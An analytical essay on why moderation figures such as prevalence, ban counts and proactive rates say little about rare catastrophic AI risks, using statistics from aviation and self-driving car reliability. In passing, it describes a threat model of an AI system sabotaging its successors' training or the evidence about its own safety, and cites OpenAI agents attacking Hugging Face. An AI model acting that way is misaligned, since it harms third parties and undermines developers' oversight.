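# What high-volume moderation metrics can and cannot show about rare catastrophic AI risks

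## The argument and the terms it uses

Trust and safety is the work of finding and acting on users' rule-breaking on an online service. A team that does this for a large service deals with millions of violations a month and guides its work with figures such as prevalence (the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content) or the number of posts removed and accounts banned. Companies that build advanced AI systems employ such teams, but they also try to prevent far more severe harms, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people, or sabotage by an AI system that an organisation relies on. A harm like that may happen once, or never. One argument in AI safety holds that the everyday figures carry little information about such harms, so a company could improve those figures every quarter and still not know whether a catastrophe had become more or less likely.

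No single text seems to make the whole argument. Parts of it appear in company policies and critical papers, most of which concern how developers test models for dangerous abilities and have little to do with moderation.

### How trust and safety reached AI companies

In the early 2000s, the online marketplace eBay had a trust-and-safety department that dealt largely with fraud between buyers and sellers. Social networks adopted the term and broadened the work. They wrote rules on spam, harassment, terrorist propaganda and sexual images of children, hired thousands of reviewers, and trained classifiers (models that sort content or accounts into allowed and suspect) to find violations before anyone reported them.

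AI companies adopted the same arrangement when they opened chat models to the public, with usage policies in place of community standards and conversations in place of posts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Safeguards team that works with outside experts to test its models on the topics its Usage Policy covers, including fraud and incitement to violence. A separate document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the Usage Policy and to research on societal impacts. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similarly separates its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe harm, from the rest of its safety work.

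The line between catastrophic risks and everyday moderation can move. In April 2025 OpenAI narrowed the risks that its framework tracks to those that meet five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The framework stopped tracking manipulation of people by AI systems, which Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI would instead handle through its terms of service and by monitoring use after release. Those are trust-and-safety tools, so a risk once tracked alongside catastrophic ones moved to the kind of work that produces everyday metrics. The division of staff is also in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that the team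 remains.

### What the companies call catastrophic

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic used similar numbers in 2023. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that nobody had justified these numbers or explained why the threshold should be 10,000 deaths and not 100,000. Anthropic's current policy gives no number and refers to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The difference hardly matters here, because on either definition the events are so large that a monthly count of them would be zero.

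Such a harm could come from misuse, in which a person causes it with an AI system's help, or from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), ties the two to different remedies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, whereas loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back.

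Anthropic sets two misuse thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A system crosses it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely.

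OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the company's current scheme, which grades capabilities as High or Critical. A news story from the same day, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), quotes the definitions: a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical model could "introduce unprecedented new pathways". The scheme calls for safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical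 cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company "cannot rule out" capability at that level. The definitions may change, because OpenAI has begun to rewrite the framework, according to Constantin's August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic's threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The worry is sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

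All these thresholds concern what a system could do, so a company can cross one before any harm has occurred, or even before the model in question exists. Anthropic has a further threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress, and it declared in a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

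### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. Trust-and-safety metrics count frequent events.
2. Catastrophes from AI are rare, and the worst kinds have never happened.
3. Evidence about the frequent events bears on catastrophes only if something links the two.
4. Nobody has shown such a link.

Companies mostly accept that the metrics count frequent events. Anthropic revises its policy and its classifiers "based on how our models are being used in practice", meaning the traffic it gets. The premise fits headline figures best. A company can also keep a separate count of, say, requests about pathogens, which would be much smaller but would still include only the requests that a person or an automated system caught.

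Anthropic states the rarity of catastrophic AI risks most plainly in the post introducing its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), where it describes the policy as an attempt to address "AI risks that are not present at the time the policy is written". Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. They expect "not just the unexpected, but the unexpectable", meaning outcomes that no list of warning signs drawn up in advance would contain.

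Measuring something that people cannot observe directly requires a link to data they can observe, which Kasirzadeh calls a measurement model. Her example is the risk that an offender will reoffend, which analysts estimate from criminal history and drug involvement. The estimate is valid to the extent that it reflects that risk, and reliable to the extent that it is consistent across assessors and contexts. Kasirzadeh applies this to Anthropic's 2023 policy, where the observable data she lists are model capabilities, scores on dangerous tasks, the deployment setting and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but not moderation counts.

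Probability theory gives a sharper version. Let H be the hypothesis that catastrophic risk is high, and M this month's figure. Then

P(H | M) / P(not H | M) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(M | H) / P(M | not H)].

The last ratio compares the figure's probability if the risk is high with its probability if the risk is low. If the ratio is 1, the figure doesn't change the odds. A link is anything that makes the ratio differ from 1.

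Suppose a company flags a million conversations in a month, ten of them from people who seriously intend to build a biological weapon. If those ten become twenty and nothing else changes, the total rises by 0.001 per cent. Chance alone moves a count of a million independent events by about a thousand, or 0.1 per cent, from one month to the next, so nobody reading the total would notice that the weapon conversations had doubled.

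Ban counts reveal even less about misalignment, because they record what users did, and an AI system could commit sabotage without any user breaking the rules. If the danger first arises inside a developer's own company, as Anthropic expects, it may not even involve the service where the team counts violations.

The argument depends most on its remaining claim, that nobody has shown a link, but this claim has the least direct support. Its defenders can cite the problems with purpose-built tests. Anthropic concedes that the science of model evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers" on whether a model has passed a threshold. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet the same tests do not show that it is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are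 released before such studies end. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field.

Usage data might contain something that tests designed for catastrophic risk miss, because they record what real people try to do with a model and a capability test does not. So even if those tests cannot settle the question, it does not follow that figures designed for spam and fraud cannot. The premise is that no sound demonstration exists, so a single one would overturn it.

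Developers sometimes use what they have observed to argue about risks they have not observed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. It also lists a limitation: capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case the earlier models would be a poor guide. The report at least tries to explain why its evidence bears on the risk and how that inference could fail. But its evidence is experience with models, so an inference from a count of users' violations would need a separate argument.

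### Three conclusions, and what each needs

People can draw three conclusions from these premises: that the metrics do not measure catastrophic risk, that improving the metrics does not reduce it, and that good figures create false confidence. These conclusions are easy to confuse, and some are much better supported than others.

The conclusion that the metrics do not measure catastrophic risk depends on all four premises, and even together they support only a weaker version of it. If nobody has shown a link between the metrics and catastrophic risk, nobody is entitled to read the metrics as a measure of that risk, though a link may still exist. This weaker conclusion is enough for most practical purposes, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever presents a falling violation rate as evidence about catastrophes.

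The four premises do not imply that improving the metrics fails to reduce catastrophic risk, because they concern evidence and this is a claim about causes. A safeguard can lower a risk that its own statistics fail to measure. Moderation and protection against catastrophic misuse also share some tools. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends restrictions on model behaviour or measures for quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations. In October 2024 it planned to defend against weapons misuse with access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of the model's outputs, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). Much of this is trust-and-safety work. The causal conclusion requires a further premise, that whatever improved the figures did not affect the routes to catastrophe. This is plausible where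 a team cut prevalence by removing more spam, but much less plausible where it closed a jailbreak that also worked for questions about pathogens. The conclusion therefore holds for some improvements and fails for others, and the metric alone is not enough to tell which.

The worry about false confidence combines the weaker claim about measurement with an empirical claim that managers, regulators or the public take good moderation figures as a sign of safety from catastrophe. The best-known complaints of this sort are about companies' safety policies, not their moderation figures. Kasirzadeh warns that the open-ended safety levels in Anthropic's first policy might create a "false sense of safety" by suggesting that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities. Collman and colleagues accuse five companies of "unwarranted confidence" because the companies' frameworks treat the dangers they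 have identified as a complete list and put no probabilities on any others. Their review covered documents from 2025 and earlier, before Anthropic began to publish reports that assess its overall level of risk. Neither work shows anyone being reassured by a ban count. The companies' documents keep usage policy and catastrophic risk apart, which is some evidence that the companies know the difference, although OpenAI's transfer of manipulation to usage monitoring shows that a risk can move from one category to the other.

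"Unwarranted" is also the better word because a manager who infers from a falling violation rate that catastrophic risk is low may be right, but only by luck.

### Two replies

Both replies start from the premise that catastrophes are missing from the data, and both try to link the data to them. The first is that if small and large harms belong to a single heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but make up much of the total harm, then the small harms help estimate how often to expect large ones. The second is that near misses, events that went part of the way to a serious accident and stopped, can serve as evidence in place of the missing catastrophes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 revision, relies on a similar idea when it predicts that small-scale misuse will probably "happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse",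 at least for models that a company can withdraw. OpenAI has also treated an accident as this kind of evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, which cites the incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face as one of two developments that underscored the growing risks of more capable systems.

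## What prevalence and enforcement counts measure

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treats prevalence as its main measure of how well it moderates them. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Rosen, then Meta's vice-president of integrity, called it "the most important metric" because it captures what people still see after the company has applied all its safeguards. Meta also publishes its method in enough detail to work out which harms the measure can detect.

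### From sampled views to a percentage

Meta counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, or when a person clicks to enlarge a photo or video. The company draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the content behind each one as violating or not. They check the entire post, even if the person who scrolled past saw only part of it. Two reviewers may label the same item, with a third to break a tie. For each kind of violation, Meta then calculates

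prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content.

Most violations are so rare that reviewers would waste much of their time on a simple random sample, so for some types Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. Suppose Groups account for 10 per cent of all views and Feed for the other 90 per cent, and that nudity appears in 1 per cent of Groups views and 0.1 per cent of Feed views. If reviewers take half their sample from each, 0.55 per cent of the sample will show nudity. To estimate prevalence across all views, analysts have to weight each part by its share of views, which gives 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%.

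Meta reports the result as a range, such as 0.18 to 0.20 per cent, to show sampling uncertainty. If the company repeated the measurement 100 times with fresh samples, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true figure. A simple random sample would need roughly 730,000 labelled views to produce a range that narrow, so the heavier sampling greatly reduces the labelling needed.

### What a count of views leaves out

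Meta states the main assumption behind prevalence, which is that the impact of violating content is "proportional to the number of times that content is viewed".

Prevalence counts every violating view equally, however severe the violation. Suppose that one policy covers both crude threats and instructions for making weapons, and that a service has ten billion views in a quarter. A joke about punching a politician gets a million views, and a working protocol for a biological weapon gets one. The joke adds 0.01 percentage points to prevalence, and the protocol adds a millionth of that. If moderators remove the joke after 500,000 views and miss the protocol, reported prevalence falls by practically as much as if they had caught both. Reviewers would probably miss the protocol too, since a random sample of 100,000 views would have a one-in-100,000 chance of including it.

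A measure of harm would have to weight each view by the harm it does. If item *i* gets v_i views and each view does s_i harm, total harm is the sum of s_i × v_i over all violating items, whereas prevalence uses only the sum of v_i. The two rise and fall together as long as s_i is about the same for every item. That is a fair approximation for nudity, where the harm falls on the viewer. With weapon instructions, the harm falls on other people and depends on what the reader does next, so one competent reader who acts on them could cause more harm than a million who are only curious.

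Some violations appear too rarely in Meta's samples for it to estimate their prevalence, so it can give only an upper limit. Meta gives the example of a 0.04 per cent limit for terrorist propaganda, or no more than 4 views in 10,000. On a service with ten billion views, the number of propaganda views could then be anywhere from zero to four million. When reviewers find few violations or none, the limit mostly reflects how many views they labelled. Meta warns that such a limit may move between reports by a few hundredths of a percentage point, about the size of the limit itself, without any real change in prevalence.

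The measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 per cent of views, but not private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A chat with an AI model is more like one of those conversations than like a public post, because it normally has one reader, so an AI company that wanted to copy Meta's method would have to count something other than views.

### Why the latest figures moved

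Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that prevalence stayed steady in most areas during the first half of 2026, with two exceptions. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both services, to 0.20–0.21 per cent on Facebook and 0.14–0.15 per cent on Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events.

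Changes in labelling can also move the figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which came out in March and covers late 2025, shows the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rising by about half, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributed this apparent rise to better training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples, and did not claim that users were seeing more nudity. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had given largely the same explanation for increases in nudity, violent content and bullying.

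In March Meta also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports, so the figures for early 2026 should be the first they affect. The fall in nudity on Facebook was about 0.03 percentage points, no larger than the rise on Instagram that Meta had blamed on labelling. Meta may well be right that better enforcement caused the fall, but the figures alone cannot distinguish that from a change in how prevalence was measured.

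Prevalence can also be misleadingly low if similar language models both remove content and label the samples used to estimate it. Any kind of post that the models fail to recognise would be neither removed nor counted. Human checks can guard against this, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that experts will continue to evaluate the systems and measure their performance. However, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* relays a Financial Times report of complaints inside Meta that the change is happening too quickly and that the company lacks sufficient metrics of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

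### Counting users in distress

AI companies can estimate the share of users or messages that show signs of a problem, rather than the share of views. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users belong to more than one group. The shares of messages are much lower, at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03 per cent, so the choice of denominator affects how common these problems appear.

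OpenAI cautions that these conversations are so uncommon that "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the reported numbers significantly, and it expects that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. Yet 0.15 per cent is 1,500 people in every million. The share of users who are seriously planning a mass-casualty attack might be one in many millions, or zero, so it would be far harder to estimate.

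The shares describe users in distress, and the harm depends partly on how often the model responds badly to them. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in live traffic by 65 per cent, both in conversations about psychosis and mania and in those about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rate before or after the update.

Partly because live traffic contains so few relevant cases, OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 such conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91 per cent of the updated model's responses as compliant, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI notes that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. The tests provide more information about hard cases, but they cannot measure how often failures occur in live traffic.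 A developer can test for catastrophic misuse in the same way, but only for dangers it has thought of in advance.

### Counting bans

An enforcement count is simpler than prevalence because it needs no sample or denominator. Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received and bans it reversed on appeal.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
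|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The number of bans is roughly the number of accounts multiplied by the share that break a rule and the share of rule-breakers the company catches. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. They would have risen eightfold even if the number of accounts had stayed the same and rule-breaking had halved, as long as the share of rule-breakers caught rose from 5 to 80 per cent. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total alone whether misuse increased.

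Accounts are also a poor proxy for people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two linked Iranian surveillance units that held 16 accounts between them, and a reseller whose one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Someone who registers fake accounts in bulk can add thousands of bans to the total without increasing the number of people who intend harm. Banned users who return under new names also raise the count each time they are caught. Meta (2026) observes that its work against scammers and other organised groups displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them".

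The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. Anthropic named only Usage Policy violations when it reported 1.1 million bans for late 2024 and 690,000 for early 2025. By January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts access from places where it does not offer its models. The published totals do not separate bans by policy, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million concern harmful use and how many concern location. In May 2026 Anthropic used the regional policy to ban the accounts in two biological cases, which involved research on toxins with possible uses in both medicine and weapons. In the total, those bans count the same as a ban on an ordinary customer who hid where they lived.

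The jump in successful appeals may mean that Anthropic banned accounts more broadly and less accurately in 2026, although a more lenient review would have the same effect. Either way, we can't infer an error rate for bans in general, because appeals in that period amounted to only about 3.5 per cent of bans, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, illustrate the effect of detection. In the first half of 2025 the company reported 613 items, all found by hash matching, which compares uploaded files with a database of known images. In the next six months, when it was also using classifiers, it reported 5,005. The total reached 15,079 in the first half of 2026, but hash matching accounted for 12,614 of those reports,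 so the new classifiers cannot explain the whole rise. More users, more uploads or wider scanning could also have contributed.

Social networks supplement their removal counts with a proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation worldwide in the first half of 2026, and found more than 97 per cent of them proactively. Rosen conceded in 2021 that this rate does not measure what the company is missing. It leaves out any item that neither the software nor a user notices. On a social network, other users can at least report a bad post, but a conversation with a chatbot usually has no bystander, so an AI company mostly lacks that check.

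Precision, the share of removals that were correct, has the same limitation. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates it by sampling content it has already acted on. The figures for the end of June 2026, about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, imply that roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. They don't measure what Meta should have removed but didn't.

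### When the number becomes a target

Rosen wrote that prevalence "is how we measure our work internally", so Meta used it to guide its staff as well as to inform the public. Prevalence has an advantage over a removal count as a target, because a team can raise the number of removals by deleting harmless posts but cannot lower prevalence that way.

The danger is in the harms that the metric omits. Bejar (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that once Meta establishes a metric, employees get "concrete incentives" to move it, and that metrics help decide how many people work in a department. Bejar led Facebook's safety engineering from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 to consult for Instagram for two years. By his account, managers had no way to understand a problem that the company's systems did not measure.

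Bejar's evidence came from surveys of users' experiences. In one, 51 per cent of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1 per cent of those people reported the content, and only 2 per cent of those who reported it got it taken down. That is about 100 people for every 510,000 who had a bad experience. Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8 per cent said they had been bullied in the past week, and 13 per cent said they had received unwanted sexual advances. The researchers had revised the last figure down from 24.4 per cent, so the surveys had measurement problems too. But prevalence would miss much of this harm even if Meta measured it perfectly, because it does not cover private messages, and Bejar's earlier team had found that well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported broke no rule.

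The gap between the surveys and the official figures has since come up at a trial in New Mexico, where Bejar called Meta's statistics "misleading" (Newsmax, *Ex-Meta Exec*, 2026). An internal survey had found that 16.3 per cent of users saw nudity or sexual activity on Instagram within a week, while Meta's public report put such content at 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of views. Both figures could be right, because content that makes up a tiny share of views can still reach a large share of users. If a fraction *p* of views show nudity and a person sees *n* posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is 1 − (1 − p)^n, assuming that the posts are spread evenly. With *p* at 0.025 per cent, the chance reaches 16.3 per cent at about 710 posts a week, or roughly 100 a day.

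Meta defends its definitions by saying that it can enforce policies accurately and consistently at scale only if they are precise. The dispute continued in August 2026 in a case that 29 states brought against the company. IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims 100 Times More Teens Saw Graphic* describes Bejar's claim in the case that some harms were up to 100 times more common in internal research than in Meta's public figures. Meta denies the allegations and accuses the states of taking evidence out of context.

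In 2025, Meta changed its moderation policies to reduce mistaken removals, and it reported that it had cut its mistakes by half. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that in the first quarterly data after the change, violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook went up while total removals went down. Later that year, Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* objected to Meta's claim of success on the grounds that a company that removes far less will make fewer wrongful removals. The timing does not prove that the drive against mistakes caused the increases, but it fits the usual worry about targets, that a team can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the opposite kind.

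All this evidence comes from a social network, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures do not show whether either company rewards staff for improving them. If either does, the same incentive would apply. A team trying to lower the share of violating conversations could gain a lot by blocking a popular kind of spam, but would gain almost nothing from spending weeks on one user who might be making a pathogen.

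### Severity ranking and escalation

Trust-and-safety staff can fairly reply that they don't work from these totals alone. They rank cases by severity and pass the worst to specialists, with separate channels for child abuse, terrorism and threats to life. Meta said in late 2025 that it was focusing enforcement on high-severity violations and illegal activity. It is handing more moderation to AI but keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, such as informing the police when the law requires it. Its investigators treat terrorist organisations, fraud and covert influence operations as separate threats. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes cases where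 a child appears to be in imminent danger.

AI companies have similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates suspicious activity, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. Its leads come from outside partners and public sources as well as the company's own detection tools, so it can learn of cases that the company's classifiers missed. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how actors organise and direct an attack now separates high-risk from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. Nobody could have learned this from the total number of accounts the company banned in 2025, which was more than two million.

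The reply is a good defence of the teams but a weaker one of the metrics, because even the counts for severe categories mix very different cases. Meta's 660,000 reports include both adults who ask a child for a picture and children in immediate danger. Anthropic's much smaller category, with 193 reports in early 2026, combines grooming, enticement and trafficking with imminent risk to a minor. Companies could publish finer categories, which would help with harms that occur often enough to count.

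Severity ranking also depends on someone recognising that a case is severe. Moderators have seen a great deal of child abuse and terrorist propaganda, and they can search databases of known abuse images. An investigator looking for the early stages of an AI-assisted pandemic has no comparable collection of past cases. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. The company did eventually investigate those accounts, so a specialist team can find what a classifier lets through. But Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has identified, not as typical misuse. The number of cases a team finds also depends on how many investigators it has and where they look, as well as on how many dangerous users there are.

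## What can be inferred when no catastrophe has been observed

An AI company's count of catastrophes so far is zero, however many investigators it hires. Statisticians have a standard way to calculate an upper limit on an event's probability from a count of zero. The limit depends on how many chances the event had to occur, and a useful limit for very rare harms requires an enormous number of chances.

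### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of a clean run, with no event at all, is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean run would take a lot of luck, so by convention analysts rule out any p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, p could still be as high as 1 per cent.

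Meta's example of a 0.04 per cent upper limit for terrorist propaganda fits the rule of three. Since 3/0.0004 is 7,500, reviewers could establish that limit by checking a simple random sample of about 7,500 views and finding no propaganda. At a minute per view, one person could do this in a little over three weeks of full-time work.

Catastrophic help is help without which someone could not have carried out a mass-casualty attack. To show that fewer than one conversation in a billion gives such help, an AI company would have to check about three billion conversations and find none that do. At one minute per conversation, this would take nearly 28,000 people a full year.

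The reviewers would also have to make almost no mistakes. If they miss half of the dangerous conversations, the company needs six billion conversations instead of three billion to reach the same limit. If they miss every case of a certain kind, such as a weapons project split into innocent-looking questions, the company can infer nothing about that kind from finding no cases. False alarms are a problem too. A reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a million would flag 3,000 out of three billion, while a true rate of one in a billion would add only about three real cases.

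Meta acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and its double review would catch some of them. If two reviewers each wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag the same one only once in a million. In practice, they would probably misjudge the same difficult conversations. Specialists could reread the 3,000 conversations, but they might not be able to tell from the text whether an answer would have made an attack possible.

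### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this limit when computers began to control aircraft, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not establish such a low rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

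Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether finding and fixing bugs was a shortcut. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to become reliable enough, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

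In the other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a period without failure. On their model, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer would therefore have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting even odds of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers might build software that reliable, but argued that nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

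Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still stood by their basic message. They noted that longer tests are limited by how far one can trust the "test oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. An AI company that used a model to label its three billion conversations would likewise be limited by how far it could trust the labels.

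The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used this rate to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. This is the rule of three again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Since even good cars will have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles.

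A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, although a fleet that large would require selling the cars before anyone has shown they are safe.

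A popular chat service resembles the large fleet, and its operator may not need reviewers, because people would notice a catastrophe just as they notice a fatal crash without watching footage of every journey. The company could therefore point out that none of a year's n conversations led to a catastrophe. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/n on the risk per conversation. But if the service has n conversations next year as well, the expected number of catastrophes that year could be as high as n × 3/n = 3. Because n cancels out, a year without a catastrophe is compatible with an average of three catastrophes a year, whether the service handles a million conversations a year or a trillion. To bring the limit down to one catastrophe a century, the company would need 300 years without one.

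This result means that almost all confidence that the true rate is far below three catastrophes a year must come from something other than the clean record. It is not a forecast of three catastrophes a year.

### How far the answer depends on prior belief

Bayesian statistics lets an analyst include that other knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the record. Suppose she considers two hypotheses about a service. Either it is dangerous, and one conversation in a billion leads to catastrophe, or it is comparatively safe, and one in a trillion does. She gives the dangerous hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, and then the service has three billion clean conversations. A clean run that long has a probability of about 5 per cent if the service is dangerous and 99.7 per cent if it is safe, so the chance that it is dangerous falls to

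(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.997) ≈ 0.0055,

or roughly half a per cent. The table gives the result for other starting points, and for a dangerous rate ten times lower.

| Chance of "dangerous" at the start | After 3 billion clean conversations, if dangerous means 1 in a billion | The same, if dangerous means 1 in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 43% |

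The same record is compatible with answers from 0.05 to 43 per cent. In the right-hand column, the record barely changes the analyst's view, because a service with a catastrophe rate of one in ten billion would probably run that long without one.

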